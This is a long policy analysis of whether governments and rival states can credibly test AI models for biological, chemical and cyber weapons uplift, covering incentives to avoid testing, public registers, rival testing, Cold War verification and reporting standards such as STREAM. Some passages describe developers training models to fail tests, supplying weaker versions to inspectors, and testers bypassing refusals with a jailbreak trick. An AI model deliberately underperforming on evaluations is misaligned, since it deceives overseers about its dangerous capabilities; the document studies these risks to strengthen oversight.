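There is good experimental evidence that individuals avoid inconvenient information. In a 2007 experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked participants to divide money with a stranger. Option A paid the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each $5. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose the fair option, B.

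Other participants saw only their own payments. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, in which case A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never did. When the two people's interests did conflict, only 37% now chose the fair option. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the experiment, reports that in those cases everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6, while 75% of those who had looked chose the fair split.

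Larson and Capra suspected that some people had only wanted to avoid an extra click. They repeated the experiment with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not, so that both choices took the same effort. They also kept the choices anonymous, even from the experimenters. Even then, 53% chose not to look, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. The sample was small, since only half of the 54 students made these decisions, but later research supports the result. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025) and found that 45% of 3,332 participants avoided the information.

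The rate of ignorance ranged from 16% to 73% between studies, so it depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua report that ignorance fell sharply in one experiment when participants saw the information unless they chose to hide it. People also seek information more readily when it is unlikely to create a moral obligation. But some participants may not have been paying attention.

The students in the experiment were deciding about a dollar, whereas a government may have to live with the consequences of ignorance for years. A government also has security agencies whose job is to find out unpleasant things. But the stakes for an individual minister can be very like those in the experiment, because someone who never saw a warning is harder to blame. The experiments make it believable that officials would avoid a test result, but they can't show how often governments do.

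### Reasons to test thoroughly

Governments also have strong reasons to want the truth. A terrorist could use a country's own model against its citizens, and the government would have to explain why it hadn't looked for the danger. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the United States was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, because officials feared that AI could enable biological attacks. If this fear doubled the value of knowing in the game from 10 to 20, the full test would be worth +4, and the government would run it even without a penalty.

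Governments also want to know what their rivals' models can do. To find out, they need skilled testers and good methods, which they could easily use on their own models. A state with an active weapons program would also want to measure uplift carefully to learn whether the model was worth using.

These motives give a government reason to test well, but not to publish the results. In the game, a government that tests thoroughly in secret gets the full benefit of 10 and avoids the loss of 40 for as long as nobody finds out. An intelligence agency could also find uplift while the ministry that signs the compliance report never asks about it, in which case the ministry would sign a misleading report in good faith.

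Some governments may also be willing to act against a leading company. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and that the company said it would disable both models for all customers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that governments always protect their national champions. It is weaker evidence that they will publish unfavorable test results, because a government can restrict a model without disclosing what it knows about it.

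### Have governments avoided weapons tests?

The public record contains no clear case of a government that cut, delayed or hid a weapons-uplift test of an AI model because it feared the result. However, several public reports from the United States describe secrecy and lost expertise, which would make such behavior easier.

The clearest reports concern publication. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described the government's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as tiny, without a permanent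 leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

The rules for testing are also secret. CBS News reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework in August for testing frontier models but had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*). Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential. An outsider who does not know what the framework requires can't tell a thorough test from a light one.

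None of this proves that the government was hiding bad news. An administration that took the danger seriously might also stop publication, because a detailed account of what a model can do could help a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service. CAISSI also still does some public work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemical-risk tests, through a partnership with the center.

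A government can also lose the ability to test well without deciding to. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) cites three former officials who said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. Staffing cuts early in Trump's second term then depleted that expertise. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its expertise to manage AI. A team with too few specialists will miss uplift whatever the reason for the shortage, though these cuts are not evidence of strategic ignorance about AI.

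All these reports are about one country, where officials talk to journalists, so the lack of similar reports about China or other states is very weak evidence that those governments test more openly. A decision not to test also leaves little to leak.

### What would change the incentives?

Three remedies are a duty to test, lighter consequences for governments that report their own findings, and a public register of tests begun. The table extends the earlier game by letting the government test lightly or in secret. It assumes that a light test satisfies the duty and that nobody discovers a secret test. A government that hides a finding claims not to have tested, and incurs the penalty of 8 where there is one.

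| What the government does | No rules | Penalty of 8 for not testing | Same penalty, and a reported finding costs 20 instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Tests lightly, publishes any result | −1.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Tests fully, publishes any result | −6 | −6 | +2 |
| Tests fully in secret, publishes only a null | +10 | +6.8 | +6.8 |

A duty to test prevents a government from staying ignorant by not testing at all. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a regulator could perfectly control how companies gather information, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to have that control. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A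 duty to test AI models could easily end up the same way, with every government's models passing a fixed set of questions that reveals little about what a skilled user could do with them.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that raising the standard for certification can give buyers better information. For an AI ban, the duty to test would also have to specify how strong the test must be.

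No court can fine a powerful state, but other governments could agree to treat an untested model as though it exceeded the threshold. They would then take silence as a sign of a bad result, as in Grossman's example. A government also couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what its model could do, but only if the others were willing to act on that assumption against a country they trade with.

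Lighter consequences for self-reported findings are the only remedy in the table that makes the government prefer a thorough test to a light one. Once the government loses less than 25 from a reported finding, each increase in the test's accuracy does it more good than harm. A treaty could lighten the consequences by giving a government time to repair the model before a finding counted as a breach. Amazon similarly added training and filters after its radiological result, then tested again.

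A government that expects leniency has less reason to avoid building a dangerous model. Leniency should therefore depend on prompt repair, and should not extend to findings that someone else makes first. It would also be harder to justify if nobody could repair the model, for example because the developer had already released it for anyone to download.

Even with leniency, secret testing remains the most attractive choice in the table. A public register would make secret testing harder. Before a test began, the government would record the model, the type of test and a date for reporting the result, much as Active Site registered its main outcome before its trial. If that date passed without a report, outsiders could infer something from the silence, because they would know the government had a result. In the earlier example, the official's estimate would rise to 100% instead of 57%.

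A government could evade the register by running an unregistered trial first and registering only tests that it expected to pass. Strict enforcement can also discourage testing. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) found that when companies risk a fine for withholding results, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages them from looking for information. The best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. In the game, a government with no duty to test would respond to a perfectly enforced register by giving up its secret tests and learning nothing.

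The register therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test, which is easier to enforce if governments that report their findings are treated leniently. Suppose a government with a finding to hide loses 8 for claiming not to have tested, and another 40 if the finding is exposed. If it would also lose 40 by reporting the finding, it will hide it unless the chance of exposure is above 80%. If it would lose only 20 by reporting, a chance above 30% is enough to make it report. Leaks and protected whistleblowers might raise the chance above 30% in a country with a free press, but 80% would be difficult to reach anywhere.

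## Would a failed search by a rival state be more convincing?

If a rival state searches thoroughly for uplift and finds none, its result can be more convincing than the owner's, because the rival usually has something to gain by finding uplift. It could use such a finding to accuse the owner of breaking the ban, urge other countries to drop the model and embarrass a competing industry.

The earlier Bayesian example shows how much this motive matters. A null result from an owner who might report one whatever the test found lowered the official's estimate only from 30% to 14%. If a rival has no reason to clear the model, its null result from the same test would lower the estimate to 4%. The table adds ways a rival's search could go wrong, again with illustrative numbers and a 5% false alarm rate.

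| Who searches | What the official hears | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, 90% power, 30% chance of an automatic null | Null | 14% |
| Rival, 90% power | Null | 4% |
| Rival, 90% power, 30% chance of announcing uplift whatever it finds | Null | 4% |
| Rival, 36% power | Null | 22% |
| Rival, 90% power, but an owner whose model gives uplift supplies a harmless one 20% of the time | Null | 11% |
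| Rival, 90% power, never publishes nulls and keeps half its findings secret | Nothing | 19% |

The risk that a rival will exaggerate does little to weaken a null result, because a rival determined to accuse the owner won't publish one. Any null that a rival publishes therefore comes from an honest test. The risk does weaken a report of uplift, which would raise the estimate to only 54%, compared with 89% if the tester were known to be honest.

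A searcher's lack of skill matters much more than doubts about its honesty. In the table, a null result from an honest rival with a weak test persuades the official less than one from a suspect owner with a strong test. The owner knows the model best and the rival has the stronger motive to find uplift, so the two searches are most convincing together. Suppose both find no uplift, using tests that would each detect it 90% of the time. If one test missing it makes the other no more likely to miss it, the official's estimate of the chance that the model gives uplift falls to about 2%.

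A rival may also say nothing. It has little reason to publish a null result, which would help promote a competitor's model. If it finds uplift, it may keep quiet to protect its methods or to use what it found. It could even falsely report finding no uplift so that the owner doesn't fix the model, and its null results would then deserve the same suspicion as the owner's.

### What has the United States tested in Chinese models?

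No state has publicly tested a rival's model to check compliance with a ban on weapons assistance. The closest example is the US government's testing of Chinese open-weight models. The US testing center published the reports below under its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It ran the last test with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model and date of report | What the testers measured | Biology | Main result |
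|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security and censorship, on 19 benchmarks | No weapons test among the key findings | Behind US models, and much easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics and censorship | General science questions | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | General science questions | About eight months behind US models |
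| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine ability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Willingness to answer sensitive questions | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Two kinds of cyber test | None | Well below the best US models |

The tests rank models against one another. None compares people who have a model with people who don't, so none of the results is a negative finding about uplift.

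Only CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a result on sensitive biology. On a private set of questions, the Chinese company Z.ai's model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The result shows that the model is fairly willing to discuss such subjects, but not whether its answers would help anyone.

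CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place, although users can remove them from a downloaded model. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Refusals can hide much of what a model can do, as they did with gpt-oss.

The closest thing to a null result came from the test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average, which serves as a positive control. Kimi K3 didn't refuse the tasks, so refusals can't explain its failure. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence.

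The other cyber test shows how easily a rival could miss a capability. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and completed it once. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so two competent teams could honestly report opposite results. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They published it on July 23, before the planned release of the weights.

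The technical work in these reports is better than their narrow scope might suggest. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that the developer was unlikely to have trained on. It is therefore hard to dismiss the ranking as the result of picking tests that made the model look bad. For biological weapons, however, the public testing effort was very light.

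The government may have done more in private. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said its tests of American companies' models would focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Someone has probably tried similar tests on Chinese models, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone did or what they found.

### Does a rival want to find danger?

American officials have drawn two political lessons from these tests: that Chinese AI is inferior and that it is dangerous. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying "American AI dominates". It also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

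A finding that a Chinese model gave no biological uplift would weaken the case that it is dangerous but support the claim that it is inferior. Washington would therefore lose less by reporting it than the argument from motive assumes. The developer may have the opposite bias, because it wants customers to think its model is capable. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI used different benchmarks, including unpublished ones, so the difference between the estimates doesn't show that CAISI was unfair. But a government whose prestige depends on a rival's weakness too has a reason to accept a null result without looking very hard.

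A treaty that made uplift a violation could give a rival state a much stronger motive to find it. Even so, a government might not want to prove that a competitor's model was the most capable on the market, or to set a standard that its own models would fail.

### How has each side received the other's results?

American politicians quickly used the tests to argue against relying on Chinese AI. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win support for a bill to ban the company's models from government devices. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation that warned against dependence on Chinese AI, citing NIST's judgment that a Z.ai model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This political use gives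 Beijing a reason to see the tests as part of a trade dispute, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

There is less evidence of how China received them. The preface to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some idea of the likely reaction. It warns readers that the report does not represent objective facts, and describes the report's list of threats as a way to lobby for the suppression of China. This is one publication's response to a think tank, so it is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to a careful test.

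According to the translated report itself, the American evidence has a gap, because the most rigorous studies of how AI might help people make biological weapons left out Chinese models. The report still suggests that these models may be about as capable as American ones, partly because DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on text-only virology questions, against a human average of 22.6%. It also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. That is enough time for testers to run many question sets but not a laboratory trial.

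A rival state may distrust even a fair report. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst when a rival's actions are ambiguous, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Beijing could see an American finding of uplift as a pretext and a finding of no uplift as a trick. Third countries have less at stake and might judge either finding more fairly.

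### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese institutions have tested American models for biological and chemical risk more openly than CAISI has tested Chinese ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). They sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, and found that none had crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which serves as an early warning.

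This is closer to a negative finding than anything in the American reports, and it is sensibly worded. "No red line crossed" puts a limit on the danger, and the remark about the yellow zone makes clear that the tests could not show the danger was low. But the evidence came from test questions, not from people using the models. The follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro among its models. Its tasks cover errors in laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and whether models refuse to share that knowledge.

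Concordia also runs a monitoring platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how it tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Regular tests of all these models by the same methods are harder to dismiss than a single report on a competitor.

These testers differ from a rival state in motive and access. Concordia calls itself independent and does not speak for the Chinese government. Staff from Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) together. That collaboration doesn't show bias, but an American official might reasonably ask whether Concordia would judge Z.ai's models as strictly as OpenAI's.

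Access is the bigger limitation. American testers can download the leading Chinese models and examine them on their own computers, while Chinese testers usually have to send questions to an American company's service. The company can filter the answers, change the model or close the account. Without the company's help, a Chinese team can't test the strongest American models with their safeguards off, so a finding of no uplift would be weak evidence about what the US government could do with them. American officials don't appear to have responded publicly to the Shanghai results.

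### What could rivals agree on before a test?

An agreed protocol would fix the user, task, baseline, threshold and number of attempts before anyone tested the model. The rival could then not invent a standard after the test and accuse the owner of failing it, and the owner could not dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming the rival had done so. But an owner who knows the tasks can train the model to fail them. Each side could contribute some sealed tasks to prevent this, though the other would then have to accept tasks it hadn't seen. Negotiation is also slow compared with how long a model stays in use. Wu reported that the United States and China had scheduled an AI dialogue for November 2026, where they could at least have raised the subject.

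Joint runs would make it harder for a rival to hide what it found, because the owner's staff would see the same answers. Britain and the United States showed with their test of Kimi K3 that two governments can do this, but they are allies and were testing somebody else's model. Rivals would have reason to hold back. A biologist's best questions could show the other side what that biologist's government knows about weapons, and a successful answer could teach the other side something new. Each team might therefore leave out its best methods, which would make the joint test less likely to find uplift than either side's private test. The rival could still run the better test at home and keep the result secret.

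Exaggeration is easier to deal with, because a finding of uplift can come with instructions for repeating it. If a neutral laboratory follows them and finds no uplift, the accusation becomes much less convincing. Small differences between results are normal. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the exploit benchmark, and the joint report two weeks later scores it at 24%. The protocol should therefore set how close two results must be to count as a match. Publishing the instructions for a biological finding could spread the dangerous answer, so the laboratory would have to work confidentially, and both sides would have to trust it.

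To repeat a null, somebody has to repeat the whole search, preferably a team with different blind spots.

A rival that lacks skill needs a different check. Before testing GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two ordinary benchmarks to check that it was running the model correctly. It also used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which scores were 5–10% lower. An uncooperative owner could have withheld that prompt, and its rival would have slightly underestimated the model without knowing it. But matching a published mathematics score doesn't show that testers can bring out a model's full ability in biology. A positive control would help, as it did with Kimi K3, if the rival first detected uplift from a model that both sides knew to be helpful.

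### Is the tested model the one in use?

An owner could pass a rival's test by supplying a weaker model. It could train the model to do badly on biology, remove its tools or hand over an older version under the current name. The rival's motive and skill would not help, because it would be testing the weaker model.

Open weights remove much of this problem, since the owner can't send one file to the inspectors and another to the public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and chose the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its own users. The owner could still keep a stronger version for itself.

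Testers of closed models have to rely on whatever access the developer gives them. SecureBio had about a week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. This was good access by current standards, but neither version was final. Some developers run their last safety tests on the version they release, and Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records this as good practice. Outsiders normally have to trust the developer's claim that the tested version is the one released.

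A model can also change after release without anyone intending to deceive. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most models' scores stayed flat over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A rival's results from testing that model in October might not have held in November.

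Abilities can change almost as quickly. In July, GLM-5.2 was far behind Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% on the exploit benchmark. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. A null result for GLM-5.2 would have been out of date within about two months.

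Inspectors could record a hash of the tested weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. They could recompute the hash on the owner's servers at unannounced times. A match would show that the server held the same weights, but not that users had the same tools and instructions, and it would reveal nothing about any copy the owner kept elsewhere. The owner would also have to let a rival's inspectors into its data centers.

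From outside, a rival could send the same questions to the tested model and the public service and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, although filters and chance can make one model give different answers. Neither method would find a version that a government had trained in secret for its own weapons scientists.

### What happened when rivals measured each other's weapons?

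In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The disagreement was partly about geology, because an explosion at the Soviet site in Semipalatinsk sent out a stronger seismic signal than an equally large one in Nevada. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore overestimated the size of Soviet ones.

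The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada in August and one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each side brought its own instruments to the other's test site. The Americans favored measuring the yield by how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in the ground near the explosion. The Soviets favored seismic measurements from a distance, so the teams tried both methods. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

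The experiment worked because both sides wanted to measure the same physical quantity, agreed on the procedure beforehand and brought equipment they trusted. They could also measure the yield without learning how the bomb worked. Most importantly, the experiment tested the instruments, and neither side was accused of anything. Both governments wanted a treaty they could ratify, so both gained if the measurements succeeded.

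AI testers could copy this part of it. American and Chinese teams could each test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, on harmless substitute tasks and compare their results. Both would learn how far their methods disagree without having to reveal a secret model. The parallel with explosions is limited, because an explosion has a fixed yield, while a model's measured ability depends on the tester's effort and skill.

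The experts who visited biological sites had a harder question to answer. In January 1991, after the Soviet scientist defected to Britain, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw signs of an offensive program, but their hosts denied having one. That December, Soviet experts, including the senior Biopreparat official Ken Alibek, visited four American sites. Alibek later said that he saw no sign of an American offensive program, but that the Soviet authorities still wanted a report saying there was one.

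In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a wider series of visits. The visits began with nonmilitary sites, and the governments were to work out rules for military ones later. American and British teams went to several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, and voiced suspicions of their own. The governments never agreed on access to military laboratories, which mattered most to the Americans and British, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s.

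A fermenter or a test chamber can serve either a vaccine program or a weapons program, and the governments had not agreed on what would count as proof, which caused much of the trouble. The hosts also had a great deal to hide. Unlike the teams of 1988, the visitors were looking for violations, so each visit gave the other side a reason to make accusations in return. Without access to the military sites, the visitors could not have cleared Russia by finding nothing elsewhere.

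A rival's test of an AI model would be more like the 1988 experiment if both sides measured one declared model on agreed tasks, and more like the biological visits if the rival wanted to know whether a secret weapons program used a different model. Even with better access, a rival government might reject a null result it didn't want. The Soviet visit apparently convinced Alibek, but his government preferred another answer.

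## What must a report disclose before outsiders can judge a null result?

To judge a null result, outsiders need to know how likely the test was to detect uplift if the model gave any, and how likely the testers were to publish a null result regardless of what they found. Outsiders can't determine either from a report of "no significant uplift" without further details.

Suppose an official starts with a 30% estimate that a model gives uplift, then reads that a test found none. The official doesn't know whether the test had a 90% or a 36% chance of detecting uplift, and considers the two equally likely. With a 5% false alarm rate, the null result lowers the estimate to about 14%. If the official had known which test was used, the estimate would have fallen to 4% for the stronger test but only to 22% for the weaker one. Leaving out the methods makes a good test less convincing and a poor test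 more convincing, so governments with poor tests gain the most from withholding their methods.

### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories. The eight authors, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing it.

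| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the graders' qualifications and how far they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, with their uncertainty |
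| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, and what time and resources they had |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so a test rarely has to meet all 28. A report can earn full credit, half credit or none on each. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

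The elicitation criteria are the most relevant to whether testers could have missed something. Developers must state whether they tested the version they released and, if not, estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in ability. They must also describe how hard they tried to get past safeguards, for example in hours spent. Full credit requires details of prompts, tools, scaffolding and token limits, and of the data used for any fine-tuning. Saying only that testers used "custom fine-tuning" would not be enough.

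Developers must report how they recruited people for human baselines, how long those people had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well. A bored or rushed comparison group makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Readers of a null result should worry more about a comparison group that is unusually skilled or secretly uses AI, because that makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

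The interpretation criteria require developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered those results in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer lists five warning signs before testing, one of which is a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices. Any three would raise the model's risk rating. Developers must also predict how better elicitation might soon change the model's performance, state how long their teams had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements.

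STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a clear report of a very poor test could get full marks. Such a report would still be useful, because readers could see the test's flaws.

More seriously, the first version covers question benchmarks and similar automated tests but offers only provisional advice on human uplift trials. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives evaluators guidance from a network of government institutes, has the same gap.

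### What did developers leave out?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when they came out. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions. Without the last two, outsiders can't judge how hard the developer looked for uplift or whether it would have accepted evidence of it.

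These figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and each report did worse alone. On its best-documented test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google's 5 of 19.

A test's format can hide progress between models, and outsiders may miss this unless the report explains it. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its older model o1, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained that it might hide a difference. However, SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out.

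Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That comparison makes the results look much less reassuring.

All three people who wrote the comparison also helped write STREAM, so they had some interest in showing that developers needed it. However, they usually had two people score each test separately, and they invited the companies to object. They also picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers were probably less open.

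Nobody appears to have scored newer reports against STREAM, so it is hard to tell whether reporting has improved. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out side by side the tests of eight developers, including three Chinese companies, but does not grade them against the standard.

### What clinical trials can add

Medical researchers have long had to deal with selective reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues refer uplift researchers to medicine's rules. One of these rules is preregistration, which Active Site used for its main outcome. A full preregistration also fixes the planned number of participants and the analysis before anyone collects data.

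*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests how to adapt this to uplift trials. Researchers would plan for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. They would also publish p-values before and after any correction for multiple comparisons, so that readers could judge the objection Marcus raised to OpenAI's 2024 study. National AI safety institutes would keep sensitive plans in a restricted registry and arrange an independent review before a trial began.

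CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomized medical trials. It includes a flow chart showing how many people the researchers screened, assigned to each group, and analyzed, and how many dropped out and why. Dropouts can change a result. For example, if the participants in an uplift study who found the model most useful finished early and left before the final test, the model would look less helpful than it was.

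Medical researchers usually analyze patients in the groups they were first assigned to, even those who never took the drug. This is cautious in an ordinary drug trial because it tends to make the drug look less effective, but in an uplift trial it tends to make the model look less dangerous. In Active Site's trial, the model group's lead in cell culture was smaller when the team counted everyone than when it counted only regular attenders and people who finished early. The second comparison can also mislead, since regular attenders may differ between the groups, so a report should give both.

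Researchers also need to state exactly what they measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because different fields use it for different questions.

### Who controls the report?

A dishonest tester can fill in every line of a checklist, so readers also need to know who could influence the testers. Better paperwork alone would not have stopped Volkswagen from manipulating the emissions testing of its diesel cars, an example that McCaslin and colleagues cite.

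The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has a standard for this called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies the rules. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and states publicly if its access was inadequate. Some developers pay for the testing, but SecureBio discloses this and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

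SecureBio also keeps control of its methods, analysis and public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings. When SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions to itself so it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the questions others have seen.

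These rules would make it harder for a developer to commission a null result. They leave some room for selective publication, because SecureBio publishes its own reports only where it considers disclosure appropriate. An evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if no payment depends on the findings. Independence would be even harder for a government's testing agency, since the government appoints its leaders and sets its budget.

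### Six things a negative report should include

Because a negative finding depends so much on the quality of the search, six items matter especially:

- The smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Gupta and colleagues list no statistical method for Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial, which had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. If Anthropic split them evenly and counted successes, only four successes against none would have been statistically significant.
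- Attempts that failed, including the prompts and tools that testers tried, how often the model refused and where participants got stuck.
- Money and hours spent, including the time spent on elicitation.
- Access, meaning whether testers could turn off refusals, fine-tune the model and give it tools, and how long they had it.
- Every test begun, including pilots and trials that ended early, so that readers can tell whether the published null was one of several tries.
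- The exact model version, with an explanation of how it differs from the version people use.

### What can an outsider learn from the Beam trial?

Before releasing Beam as an open-weight model in November 2026, Reflection AI recruited people with no scientific or technical education beyond school. It gave them five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. A specialist scored the plans against 14 requirements that experts had drawn up.

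Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The company acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model gives novices material biological uplift.

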